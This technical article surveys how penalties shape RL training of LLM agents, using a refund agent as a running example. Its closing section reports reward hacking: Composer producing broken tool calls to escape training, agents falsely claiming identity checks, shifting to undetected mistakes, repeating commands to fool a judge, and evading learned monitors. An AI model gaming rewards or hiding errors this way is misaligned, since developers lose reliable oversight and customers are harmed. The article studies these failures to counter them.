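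The simpler choice for errors that are harmful in themselves is never to let the penalty reach zero. The developer can phase out the penalties for malformed calls and repeated lookups, but keep a constant minimum penalty for skipped checks and wrong payments that is larger than the benefit of making those errors.

### Letting the error rate set the penalty

A schedule changes the penalty according to the number of training updates, regardless of how often the agent errs. An alternative is to set a limit on how often an error may happen and raise the penalty while the agent exceeds that limit.

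Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, make the case for this in medicine. Their benchmark simulates visits to a general practitioner, based on 2,428 real cases. An agent can question the patient, examine them and order tests. It then either diagnoses and treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. They argue that with a fixed penalty, an agent can simply accept the cost of unsafe decisions if it gains enough from accurate diagnoses. They therefore state the goal as a constrained problem:

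$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le \epsilon_k \text{ for each cost } k$$

$J_R$ is the expected reward of the agent's policy $\pi$, $J_{C_k}$ is the expected cost of kind $k$, and $\epsilon_k$ is the budget for that cost. The two kinds of cost are for safety failures and excessive testing.

The usual way to train for such a goal is to subtract each cost from the reward, multiplied by a strength that changes during training. With a single cost, the standard update is

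$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(v - b)\big)$$

where $v$ is the violation rate in the latest attempts, $b$ is the budget, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly the strength changes. When violations exceed the budget the strength rises, and when they are below it the strength falls.

Suppose the refund agent may skip the identity check in at most 2% of attempts but currently skips it in 20%, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The penalty for one skipped check, $\lambda$, then rises by 0.018 per update. After six updates it reaches 0.108, just above the 0.1 that the agent gains by skipping, and training begins to favour checking. The developer doesn't need to know the size of that gain. Once skipping falls below 2%, the penalty falls by at most 0.002 per update. If it falls too far and skipping returns, the penalty rises again, which wouldn't happen if it faded to zero on a fixed schedule.

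At any moment, though, this is still an ordinary subtracted penalty, so the agent can trade a violation for a better outcome. The rule only adjusts the size of the penalty until such trades are rare enough on average. A budget of 2% permits one skipped check in every fifty attempts. If even a single violation is unacceptable, the developer should block it outside training, for instance by having the payment system refuse any refund without an identity check.

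Chen and colleagues trained a model with Constrained GRPO (C-GRPO), which adds adjustable penalties of this kind to GRPO. The model did better than one trained by reinforcement learning without constraints, but its rate of safety failures remained high, and they conclude that it is still far from clinically acceptable. A rising penalty punishes unsafe decisions more heavily, but the agent still has to learn to recognize which patients need a specialist.

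Their tests of existing models, without further training, show why this is difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to refer 77.1% of the patients who needed a specialist and unnecessarily referred 13.4% of those who didn't. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3% of the necessary referrals, but it unnecessarily referred 71.8% of the patients it could have treated. A penalty on missed referrals alone could push an agent from missing referrals to making unnecessary ones, without making it any better at telling which patients need a specialist. The benchmark's safety cost therefore includes both kinds of mistake. A shop would likewise need to limit refused refunds as well as wrong ones.

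An adjustable penalty also depends on an accurate detector. If the detector misses half of the skipped checks, the penalty can weaken even when the true rate of skipped checks is nearly twice the budget. False alarms can be worse. Suppose the budget is 2% and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the attempts in which the agent checks the customer's identity and pays the refund. Even an agent that always checked would exceed the budget, so the penalty would keep rising until the agent handled fewer refunds. A developer should measure the false-alarm rate before choosing a budget, and cap the penalty's strength.

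Adjusting the penalty strength this way works poorly for very rare errors. Suppose the agent pays the wrong customer in 0.2% of attempts and the budget is 0.1%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the strength rises by an average of only 0.0001 per update, so it would take 10,000 updates to reach 1. FAULT's training run lasted 160 updates. A larger $\alpha$ would speed this up, but with 128 attempts per update, a single wrong payment gives a measured rate of 0.8%, so the strength would jump whenever one occurred and drift down in between. For such errors, it is better to choose a fixed penalty from the confidence threshold and give the agent extra practice on cases where the mistake is easy to make.

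## Assigning the penalty to steps and turning it into an update

After setting the size of a penalty, designers must still decide which of the agent's choices it should discourage. In plain GRPO, a penalty lowers the reward for the whole episode, so every step loses the same amount. If the refund agent looks up the order correctly, skips the identity check and pays the refund, a penalty of 0.15 counts equally against all three steps. The alternative is to apply the penalty only to the step at fault.

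Spreading the penalty blames harmless steps such as the order lookup, but this unfairness shrinks over many attempts, because the agent also looks up the order in attempts where it goes on to check the customer's identity and avoids the penalty. Over enough attempts, the blame and credit for the lookup roughly cancel, while skipping the check is still discouraged. Spreading also penalizes earlier steps that made the error more likely, even if no detector could identify them. The drawback is noise, since most of the penalized steps in a long episode have nothing to do with the error, and training may end before their blame has averaged out.

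Assigning the penalty to one step removes much of this noise, but it only helps if the detector picks the right step. Xu and Gao found that strong models often fail to do this.

### How FAULT splits a penalty across steps

FAULT first sets the total penalty for an attempt, as earlier sections described, and then divides that fixed budget among the steps that the diagnoses cite. Each verified report adds the severity weight of its error to the step it cites, so an error that all three diagnoses place at the same step counts three times. FAULT multiplies the score of the earliest step with a positive weight by 1.5. Each step's share of the budget is then its score divided by the sum of all the scores:

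$$\delta_t = P\,\frac{\tilde h_t}{\sum_r \tilde h_r}$$

Here $P$ is the attempt's total penalty, $\tilde h_t$ is the score of step $t$ after the boost, and $\delta_t$ is the penalty that step receives.

Suppose a ten-step refund attempt has a total penalty of 0.21. One of its three diagnoses includes a malformed call at step 2, and all three include a skipped identity check at step 6.

| Step | Sum of reported weights | After the boost | Penalty |
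|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (malformed call) | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 6 (skipped identity check) | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| The other eight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under plain GRPO, each of the ten steps would lose 0.21. So FAULT's split mainly spares the steps that nobody complained about, and it doesn't penalize the skipped check any more than GRPO would.

FAULT also doesn't pass a penalty back to earlier steps. Reinforcement learning methods often credit each step with all the rewards that follow it, so a penalty at step 6 would also count against steps 1 to 5. Zhu and colleagues subtract the penalty only at the cited step, arguing that the diagnosis has already identified the step to penalize. This is a strong assumption. If the refund agent opens the wrong account at step 3 and the diagnoses cite only the payment at step 6, step 3 receives no penalty even though it caused the problem.

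Training can even slightly reinforce an error that the diagnoses miss. FAULT subtracts the average over all the steps in a group, so when every attempt fails, any step without a penalty gets an advantage just above zero. If the penalty above were the only one among eight failed ten-step attempts, every other step would get an advantage of about +0.003.

When fewer than two of the diagnoses can be parsed, or most get the outcome wrong, FAULT gives the attempt the average error score of other attempts with the same outcome. It still divides the resulting penalty among any steps cited for a verified error with a positive weight. If there are no such steps, it assigns the whole penalty to the last step, so a polite closing message at the end of a refund attempt could be penalized for an error that was never located.

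### Does the penalty reach the right step?

Zhu and colleagues tested this on failed ALFWorld attempts from training. Another model, Qwen3.8-Max, marked the decisive step in each attempt, the earliest one whose correction would most likely have led to success. Its input included the agent's actions and the environment's responses, but not the penalties or the training method.

The researchers then ranked the steps in each attempt by how heavily the training method had penalized them, and looked for the judge's step in that ranking. A step next to the judge's choice also counted as a match. An attempt scored 1 if a matching step ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank.

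| Method | Failed attempts | Mean reciprocal rank | Heaviest penalty within one step of the judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAULT | 300 | 0.494 | 34.1% |
| GiGPO | 300 | 0.303 | 11.9% |
| GRPO | 48 | 0.306 | 15.3% |
| Random order | – | 0.266 | 9.9% |

FAULT put its heaviest penalty on the exact step the judge chose in 82 of 300 attempts, compared with 21 of 300 for GiGPO. GiGPO compares steps taken in similar situations, so a failed attempt loses credit in any situation that a successful attempt also reached, even if the agent did nothing wrong there. GiGPO's heaviest penalty typically came five steps after the one the judge chose. GRPO did slightly better than random order only because the separate penalty for invalid actions sometimes fell on the decisive step.

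The reference labels also come from a model. When this judge labelled 48 attempts a second time, its two labels were within one step of each other for 75% of them. Nobody corrected the chosen steps and replayed the attempts to see whether they would then succeed. The comparison may also favour FAULT, because the judge labelled the earliest decisive error and FAULT gives extra weight to the earliest error it penalises. The judge and FAULT both rely on a model reading the transcript, so they may pick out the same conspicuous mistakes.

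Even on this measure, FAULT's heaviest penalty was more than one step away from the judge's choice in about two thirds of attempts. Misplaced penalties matter more for FAULT than they would for GRPO, because FAULT concentrates the penalty on few steps. In 28% of the attempts it penalized in same-outcome groups, a single step received the whole penalty, so if the diagnosis was wrong, that step was penalized for an error made elsewhere.

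It is less clear whether better placement produces a better agent. An earlier design that applied a diagnostic penalty to every step of an attempt solved 77.6% of the test tasks, against 91.0% for the full method. But that design also used a different penalty scale and a different way of combining scores, and at one point it failed to refit its severity weights, so the difference can't be attributed to step assignment alone.

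### How normalization changes the size of a penalty

Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which can make a small penalty very large.

Suppose all eight attempts at a refund fail and one of them has a penalty of 0.1. The mean reward is −0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so the penalized attempt gets an advantage of −0.0875/0.033, or −2.65. In a group where half the attempts succeed, each failure gets only −1.

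| Group of eight | Attempt | Mean subtracted | Also divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail, one penalty | The one with a 0.1 penalty | −0.09 | −2.65 |
| All fail, one penalty | The one with a 0.5 penalty | −0.44 | −2.65 |
| Four succeed, no penalties | Any failure | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Four succeed, one penalty | The failure with a 0.1 penalty | −0.59 | −1.14 |

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the severity weight when only one attempt in a same-outcome group has an error, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation in the same proportion. A malformed call and a refund to the wrong customer both get −2.65. The value depends instead on how rare the error is within the group. If four of the eight failures contain the same error, each of them gets −1. The weights still count when different errors occur in one group, but a developer who has set the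 penalty for one error at ten times that for another may find that the update often treats them alike.

The fourth row shows how much the coefficient's effect varies between groups. In the half-successful group, the 0.1 penalty puts an attempt about 0.19 below the other failures. In the group where every attempt failed, the same penalty puts an attempt 3.02 below the others, about 15 times as far.

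Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid the division for this reason in *SENTINEL*. They train customer-service agents on tasks generated to target each agent's current weaknesses. Success earns 1, and a failed attempt earns up to 0.3 for the required actions it completed. They subtract 0.1 if the attempt ends on a tool call that can't be parsed, and 0.02 for each turn that repeats the previous turn's calls. When every attempt in a group fails, rewards differ only by partial credit and penalties. They note that dividing would make these differences as large as those between success and failure. As the table shows, the penalized attempt can end up even further below zero than an ordinary failure would.

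FAULT also subtracts only the mean on ALFWorld and the shopping tasks, which keeps each penalty in the same units as the success reward. On search-based question answering, it divides by the standard deviation as well.

Leaving out the division also has a risk, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* when they trained small models to call tools. Their reward combined a score from −3 to 3 for correct calls with a score of 0 or 1 for correct format. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method and averaged the results.

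| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. This may be because the correctness reward, whose range is six times as wide as the format reward's, dominated the differences within each group. A developer who subtracts only the mean has to choose the raw sizes of the rewards carefully, because nothing rescales them later.

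GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, normalizes each part of the reward separately within the group and applies the weights afterwards:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the reward of kind $k$ for attempt $i$, and $\bar r_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch. GDPO is meant to keep distinctions that GRPO loses. In a group of two attempts, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better attempt earned one of two possible rewards or both, while GDPO doubles the advantages when it earned both rewards.

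*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a search agent.

For error penalties, GDPO would restore the severity weights if each kind of error were a separate reward. In a group of eight attempts, the only attempt with a given kind of error would get −2.65 times that error's weight. With the refund agent's weights of 0.1 for a malformed call and 1.0 for a wrong payment, that is −0.27 and −2.65 before the final rescaling. Rarity would still matter, since an attempt with an error that occurs in half the group would get −1 times the error's weight. If a developer combined all errors into a single penalty before normalizing it, the original problem would return.

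Liu and colleagues also tested a reward that works much like an error penalty. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, and in some runs added a reward for code that ran without compilation or runtime errors. With GDPO, adding this reward cut the share of programs with such errors on the CodeContests benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%, and the share of tests passed barely changed. Normalizing the rewards separately had a modest benefit, since GRPO with the same three rewards had error rates 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points higher than GDPO's across four benchmarks.

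Even with good normalization, changing a reward's weight can have little effect. In mathematics training, the reward for short answers was much easier to earn than the reward for correct ones, and the model maximized it first. Cutting its weight to three quarters or a half changed the share of overlong answers by at most about one percentage point on one competition benchmark, and only a cut to a quarter made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on that benchmark from 53.1% to 57.7%, though overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. An agent that does very little can also avoid errors easily, so a developer could give a bonus for an error-free attempt only if the agent also completes the task.

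### Where the probability goes

A negative advantage makes an action less likely. Since probabilities must add up to one, some other action becomes more likely, but not necessarily the best one.

Suppose the refund agent has found the account and can continue in three ways. 60% of the time, it pays without checking the customer's identity. 30% of the time, it makes the same mistake but first writes that it has confirmed the identity, and the detector misses this. The other 10% of the time, it checks. Now suppose the agent pays without checking, the detector flags the mistake, and this action gets an advantage of −1.

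The model computes a score for each action, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A policy-gradient step with step size 1 changes the logit of action $a$ by

$$\Delta z_a = A\,\big(\mathbb{1}[a=\text{chosen}] - \pi_a\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=\text{chosen}]$ is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others, and $\pi_a$ is the action's current probability.

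| Action | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays without checking (detected) | 60% | −0.4 | 44% |
| Claims to have checked, then pays (undetected) | 30% | +0.3 | 44% |
| Checks the identity | 10% | +0.1 | 12% |

Detected errors fall by more than a quarter. But the agent still skips the check 88% of the time, down from 90%.

The undetected mistake gains the most because the update raises every other action's logit in proportion to that action's current probability. The undetected mistake was already 3 times as likely as checking, so its logit rises three times as much, and it becomes 3.7 times as likely. More penalties of this kind can only increase that ratio, so even if they eliminated the detected mistake completely, the agent would check less than 25% of the time.

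Rewarding correct attempts can reverse this. Suppose the same update also includes an attempt in which the agent checked and got an advantage of +1. The two effects cancel for the undetected action, so its logit doesn't change, while the logit for checking rises by 1 and the logit for the detected mistake falls by 1. After one such update, the probabilities are 28% detected, 38% undetected and 34% correct. After two, they are 7%, 27% and 66%.

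This only works if the agent sometimes checks and earns more when it does. If it checks in 10% of attempts, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt to reinforce. If the undetected mistake usually leads to a successful refund, the outcome reward reinforces that mistake too. With the starting probabilities above, checking becomes more likely relative to the undetected mistake, on average, only if its reward exceeds that mistake's reward by more than the penalty on the detected mistake. Raising the penalty makes that condition harder to meet.

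The example adjusts three separate numbers, whereas a real model's actions each consist of many tokens and all depend on the same parameters. Discouraging one way of skipping the check may therefore also discourage similar ones. The example shows the direction of the update without this generalization.

### Shifting credit to the other tokens

A large number of negative updates can spread probability over many alternatives, including poor ones, and make the agent's behaviour increasingly random. Xiaomi designed the penalties for its MiMo-V2.6 models to limit this. It changes the advantages of the tokens in a faulty turn, such as one with a malformed tool call, and adjusts those of the other tokens to compensate, instead of adding a penalty to the reward.

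In an attempt with a positive advantage, the flagged tokens get zero advantage, so training no longer reinforces the malformed call. The credit they would have received goes to unflagged tokens in successful and other above-average attempts across the batch. In an attempt with a negative advantage, the advantage of the flagged tokens becomes more negative, and that of unflagged tokens becomes less negative to compensate.

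Suppose a batch has 10,000 tokens with an advantage of +0.5 and another 10,000 with −0.5, and 500 tokens in each set are flagged. The developer doubles the advantage of the flagged tokens in the below-average attempts, from −0.5 to −1.

| Tokens | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| Above average, flagged | +0.50 | 0 |
| Above average, unflagged | +0.50 | +0.53 |
| Below average, flagged | −0.50 | −1.00 |
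| Below average, unflagged | −0.50 | −0.47 |

The totals stay at +5,000 and −5,000. In practice, though, Xiaomi limits how far the unflagged tokens can change, and when a limit applies, the totals are not preserved exactly.

This method solves one of the problems in *MACO-RL*, where an otherwise good episode still reinforced its one malformed call. But in an above-average attempt, it only stops reinforcing the error and doesn't discourage it. The size of the penalty also depends on the attempt's own advantage, so unlike FAULT, this method can't extract a signal from groups where every attempt has the same outcome. Every advantage is already zero there, and Xiaomi discards these groups.

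Xiaomi uses a similar idea for coding attempts that pass the tests. A grading model ranks these attempts by quality, and training moves credit from the weaker ones to the better ones. In a comparison on coding tasks, the success rate kept improving for longer with this grading, and the number of turns stayed roughly stable instead of growing rapidly. Without it, agents increasingly hid errors or relaxed validation to pass the tests. The comparison supports redistributing credit between successful attempts, but it didn't test the penalties on individual turns.

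### Teaching a replacement

In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that penalizing a failed call discourages it without teaching the agent what to do instead. After an error, small models often repeat the same invalid call until the conversation breaks down. Their method trains the agent to recover from its own errors.

Training begins with ordinary GRPO attempts. When an attempt contains a badly formatted or incorrect tool call, the method keeps the conversation through the failed call and adds an error message. Fixed rules produce the message for format errors, while for other errors a 32-billion-parameter model compares the failed call with the correct one and writes a realistic message that shouldn't reveal the answer. The agent then makes several new attempts from that point, and GRPO compares them with each other. Because the failed call is part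 of the context, training doesn't reinforce it when the agent recovers.

On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.75%, compared with 42.75% for GRPO. Most of the improvement came from recovering from errors. Among tasks where the agent made at least one error, the share it eventually completed rose by 5.7 points on average, while success without any error rose by 1.75 points.

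Zhang and colleagues also tested whether extra training or recovery practice alone could explain the gain. GRPO with the same number of updates reached only 41.75%, so extra training wasn't the cause. Replacing the tailored messages with a single generic one gave 44.00%. So practising recovery helps a little by itself, but most of the gain comes from specific feedback. A larger model that has seen the correct call writes that feedback, although two people who read 100 of its messages judged that 96% revealed nothing about the call.

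This suits malformed calls and invalid arguments, where the real system also returns an error. It is less obviously useful for a skipped identity check, because the payment goes through without producing the error message that the agent has learned to respond to.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes another way to teach the agent a replacement action, without needing it to sample that action first. Cursor's coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one episode, so a single call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. To correct such a call, Cursor inserts a short hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint in its context, the same model assigns lower probability to the missing tool and higher probability to a valid one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint,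 for that turn only. The usual reinforcement learning continues alongside this training.

For the refund agent, the hint might be a reminder to look up the customer's identity record before paying. If the model checks 10% of the time without the hint and would check 90% of the time with it, training moves the rate without the hint towards 90%. Both ways of skipping the check become less likely, including the one the detector misses. A vaguer hint, such as "Confirm the customer's identity first", could backfire by making the model more likely to write that it has confirmed the identity without looking it up.

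The model also has to be able to act on the hint. A list of available tools is enough to correct a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but a reminder to follow the refund policy may not help a model that doesn't understand when a refund is allowed. Cursor used the method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but reports no comparison with a version trained without it, so its contribution to the finished agent is unknown.

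## How agents game penalties, and how to tell avoidance from improvement

An agent's penalties can fall because it makes fewer mistakes, but also because it attempts less, makes mistakes in a form the detector misses, or keeps its likely failures out of the training data. Developers therefore need measurements besides the total penalty to tell improvement from gaming.

### Leaving the scored sample

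Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, partly on real users' requests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor deploys a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and deploys the new version.

Cursor's agent Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and training on them as negative examples.

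Discarded attempts don't update the model, but Composer probably still learned to make malformed calls because everything else it could do on a hard task did produce an update, usually a negative one. Suppose the refund agent learns from live requests. Each request arrives only once, so training compares its reward with the average over all requests, say 0.7. On one difficult kind of request, the agent succeeds 20% of the time, so a genuine attempt has an average advantage of 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. A malformed call that gets the attempt discarded has an advantage of zero. Training keeps lowering the probability of genuine attempts, and some of that probability shifts to the malformed call. If the malformed call counts as a failure instead, its advantage is −0.7, so a genuine attempt is the better choice again.

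Comparing several attempts at the same request, as GRPO does, should largely remove this effect, because the remaining attempts' advantages then average zero.

Any rule that excludes attempts from training can give an agent a similar way to avoid penalties. Xiaomi's rules for excluding infrastructure failures are sensible, but if the refund agent could cause a timeout by sending a huge query, it could avoid the penalty on a task it was likely to fail. A developer can track the share of attempts that training discards and check whether it is rising faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

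### Attempting less

In the second, subtler case at Cursor, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and code it hadn't written couldn't lower that reward. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions.

Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. As with the refund agent's confidence threshold, a good reward makes holding back the better choice when the agent is unsure and the worse choice when it is sure. But Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in the reward function, holding back remained the better choice even when Composer was sure. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the editing rate, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the change.

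Cursor also argues that gaming is harder to sustain with real users, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas people who need the work done will object. The example of the clarifying questions only partly supports this. Users' reactions were part of the reward throughout, yet the editing rate kept falling until Cursor noticed the drop in a separate measurement.

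An agent can also attempt less by quitting episodes early. The refund agent could attempt fewer refunds by repeatedly asking each customer for another document until the customer gives up.

### Changing the form of the mistake

Training favours whichever form of a mistake the detector is more likely to miss. In an early example, agents were trained on the Atari game Road Runner, in which a bird collects points while a coyote chases it. They often learned to get themselves killed at a precise moment on Level 1. Dying sent them back to replay part of the level, where they scored more than they could on the unfamiliar Level 2.

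In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent every death on Level 1. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched the agent and blocked any move that was about to get it killed. A classifier trained on that person's decisions then took over. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked move.

Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had started dying in another place, the top right corner of the screen, where the scene presumably looked unlike the classifier's training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting training labels and retrained the classifier. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

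An agent that keeps making a penalized error isn't always gaming the penalty. Saunders and colleagues also tested agents with very large penalties but no blocking. In the table-tennis game Pong, the penalty for moving the paddle into a forbidden zone was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. The agent had nothing to gain from entering the zone, but it never completely stopped doing so.

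To find out why, they measured how often an agent that had mastered the game still tried to enter the zone. While it was still learning, it tried in about 1.2% of episodes. With learning switched off, the rate fell to 0.3%, and to zero when the agent also always took its most probable action. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoids the zone, it no longer experiences the penalty, and later updates can erase what it learned.

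A developer can often tell forgetting from gaming by looking at the reward. In Road Runner, deaths spiked a few times before the agent found the new exploit, and the reward fell during those spikes. When it did find the exploit, deaths and reward rose together.

Language models can also adapt to penalties. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to write counselling replies and, separately, short stories. The main reward came from a model of human preferences, which tends to reward superficial habits as well as good writing. Every five updates, another model read 32 responses, looked for bad habits that the preference model seemed to reward, and wrote at most one new penalty. A judging model then checked every response against the current list of penalties and subtracted 0.5 for each habit it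 found. A penalty was dropped once no sampled response triggered it.

The counselling run produced 20 penalties over 200 updates. The most common habits, such as asking several questions at once or opening with filler, fell to low rates but persisted until the end. Some less common habits, such as interrupting nearly every clause with a dash, disappeared within a few updates.

Over-explaining kept coming back in slightly different forms. At update 25, the list gained a penalty for padding a simple exercise with scientific explanation. Similar penalties followed for explaining a technique's clinical purpose (update 57), lecturing on why a symptom matters (update 102), explaining how a technique works (update 162) and giving a long explanation before proposing a technique (update 177). A separate check was supposed to reject any penalty that overlapped with one already on the list. The counselling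 model may therefore have moved to versions that the earlier penalties missed, but the model writing the penalties may also have described the same habit five times.

The story-writing run has a clearer example of a habit returning. A penalty for excessive length was added to the list at update 25, later removed, and added again at update 45. This is another reason to keep measuring an error after its penalty is removed.

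Some of the same habits appeared in another run, where the counselling model wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. These experiments penalized every habit equally and involved no tools, so they don't test severity weights or long tasks with tools. But the risk extends beyond writing style. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that models trained with penalties from a learned monitor can learn to avoid detection.

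### Moving to a different mistake

An agent can also stop making penalized mistakes and make unpenalized ones instead. If the refund agent is penalized for paying the wrong customer but not for paying the wrong amount, it can reduce its penalties without getting more refunds right.

Baldo and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to correct the preference model itself. They collected about 15,000 pairs of counselling replies, each matching a good reply that had none of the listed habits with a reply that had at least one. They added these pairs to the preference model's roughly 30,000 original training examples, retrained it, and used it to train the counselling model again.

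The preference model's score again kept rising while quality on a separate counselling benchmark rose and then fell, but the bad habits were mostly new. The preference model's accuracy on its own test data did not reveal the problem, because it was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after.

Severity weights also let an agent reduce its penalty by switching to a mistake with a lower weight. The refund agent could avoid a penalty of 1.0 for paying the wrong customer by sending a malformed payment call, which has a penalty of 0.1, and telling the customer the refund is on its way. The tenfold smaller penalty may be fair for the malformed call if the payment system simply rejects it, but no penalty covers the false promise to the customer.

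A developer should therefore track each kind of error separately, including some that carry no penalty, because a fall in the weighted total could hide a rise in mild or unpenalized errors.

### Satisfying the judge by ritual

An agent can learn to produce the signs of work that a judging model looks for without doing the work. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with extra rewards for completing each stage of a task, such as reproducing a bug or verifying a fix. A judging model checked some of the requirements. When a stage called for repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, an agent could mislead the judging model by running the same test command several times.

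Wang and colleagues added six rules, which program code can check without a judge. They penalize:

- running the same command a third time in a row
- commands that do nothing, such as a pause
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- steps before the last one in which the agent takes no action
- repeating a command within a stage when the agent has changed nothing in between.

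A programmer who runs a failing test, edits the code and runs the test again breaks none of these rules. The rules can only lower the reward, because if clean steps earned extra, the agent could collect more by adding harmless ones.

In the penalty scheme shown in the table, an attempt earns 1 for success or −1 for failure. Passing a stage adds 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one, and failing the stage subtracts the same amount. If a step breaks a rule, its reward drops to −1, unless it was already lower.

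| Attempt | Stage | Reward for an ordinary step | Reward for a step that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Passed | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Succeeded | Failed | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Failed | Passed | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Failed | Failed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

In a successful attempt, the penalty easily outweighs the benefit of fooling the judge. In a failed attempt, it doesn't. If the agent repeats a test and the judge passes the stage, the repeated step earns −1.0, which is still better than the −1.2 it would have earned if the stage had failed. The other steps in the stage rise from −1.2 to −0.8. So when every attempt in a group fails, the rules weaken the incentive for rituals but don't remove it. (When the success rate in a group is above zero but below 75%, training ignores the stage rewards and the rules, and uses only the outcome.)

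The rules still seem to have worked well in practice. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 updates with and without them. The model trained with the rules almost never repeated a command, while the one trained without them repeated commands 66.8% more than it had before training. It also made 18.7% more tool calls in total than the model trained with the rules.

The near-absence of repeated commands alone is weak evidence of improvement, because the same rules counted and penalized them, and the model could have switched to another pointless routine that no rule covered. The results on SWE-Bench-Verified are more convincing because the benchmark uses separate tests to check whether an agent has fixed real software problems. The model solved 56.0% of the problems when trained with the rules and 49.4% when trained without them, but each figure comes from a single training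 run.

Agents can learn rituals even without a model judging them. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer questions by searching the web and other sources. Training usually rewards these agents for correct answers and for following the required format, which includes making well-formed tool calls. Some agents learned to make calls that mostly had no effect on their reasoning. Others relied on the same few tools whatever the question.

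Ma and colleagues consider a tool call decorative if a meaningful change in its results doesn't change the agent's reasoning or answer, which means the agent wasn't using them. Their training method requires the agent to say whether each set of results was helpful and to cite the evidence it used. When the training system damages evidence that the agent called helpful, the agent gets a higher reward if its confidence in that evidence falls.

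A developer could test the refund agent in the same way. The agent can satisfy a rule that requires an identity lookup before each payment without reading the record. To check for this, the developer can replace the record with one that doesn't match the customer. If the agent still pays, it isn't using the lookup to decide.

### Testing for avoidance with 100 refund requests

Avoidance is easier to detect than most gaming, because a developer can count how often the agent attempts the task. Suppose that before training with penalties, the refund agent receives 100 requests and pays 80 refunds, 16 of them to the wrong customer. The table shows three possible results after training with a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong payment.

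| | Refunds | Wrong refunds | Total penalty | Errors per attempt | Correct refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 16 | 8.0 | 20% | 64 |
| Avoidance only | 40 | 8 | 4.0 | 20% | 32 |
| Better selection | 40 | 2 | 1.0 | 5% | 38 |
| Correction | 80 | 4 | 2.0 | 5% | 76 |

The total penalty falls in all three cases. It is lowest with better selection, so a developer who looked only at penalties would wrongly choose that agent over the one with correction, which makes twice as many correct refunds.

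Two other numbers separate the cases:

$$\frac{\text{errors}}{\text{requests}} = \frac{\text{attempts}}{\text{requests}} \times \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{attempts}}$$

Before training, this is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Avoidance halves the first factor and correction cuts the second to a quarter, each leaving the other factor unchanged. Better selection lowers both, reducing errors to an eighth of their original level.

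A lower error rate per attempt doesn't prove that the agent has become more careful. Suppose the original 80 refunds were 40 simple ones with 2 errors and 40 complicated ones with 14. If the agent just stopped handling the complicated requests, it would pay 40 refunds with 2 errors, as in the row for better selection. Its error rate would fall from 20% to 5% without it getting better at either kind of request.

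To tell avoidance from improvement, the developer should sort requests by something the agent can't influence, such as whether two customers share a name, and compare error rates within each kind of request. If the agent's error rate on complicated requests falls while it still attempts as many of them, the agent has improved. If it attempts almost none, there is too little evidence to tell whether it has improved.

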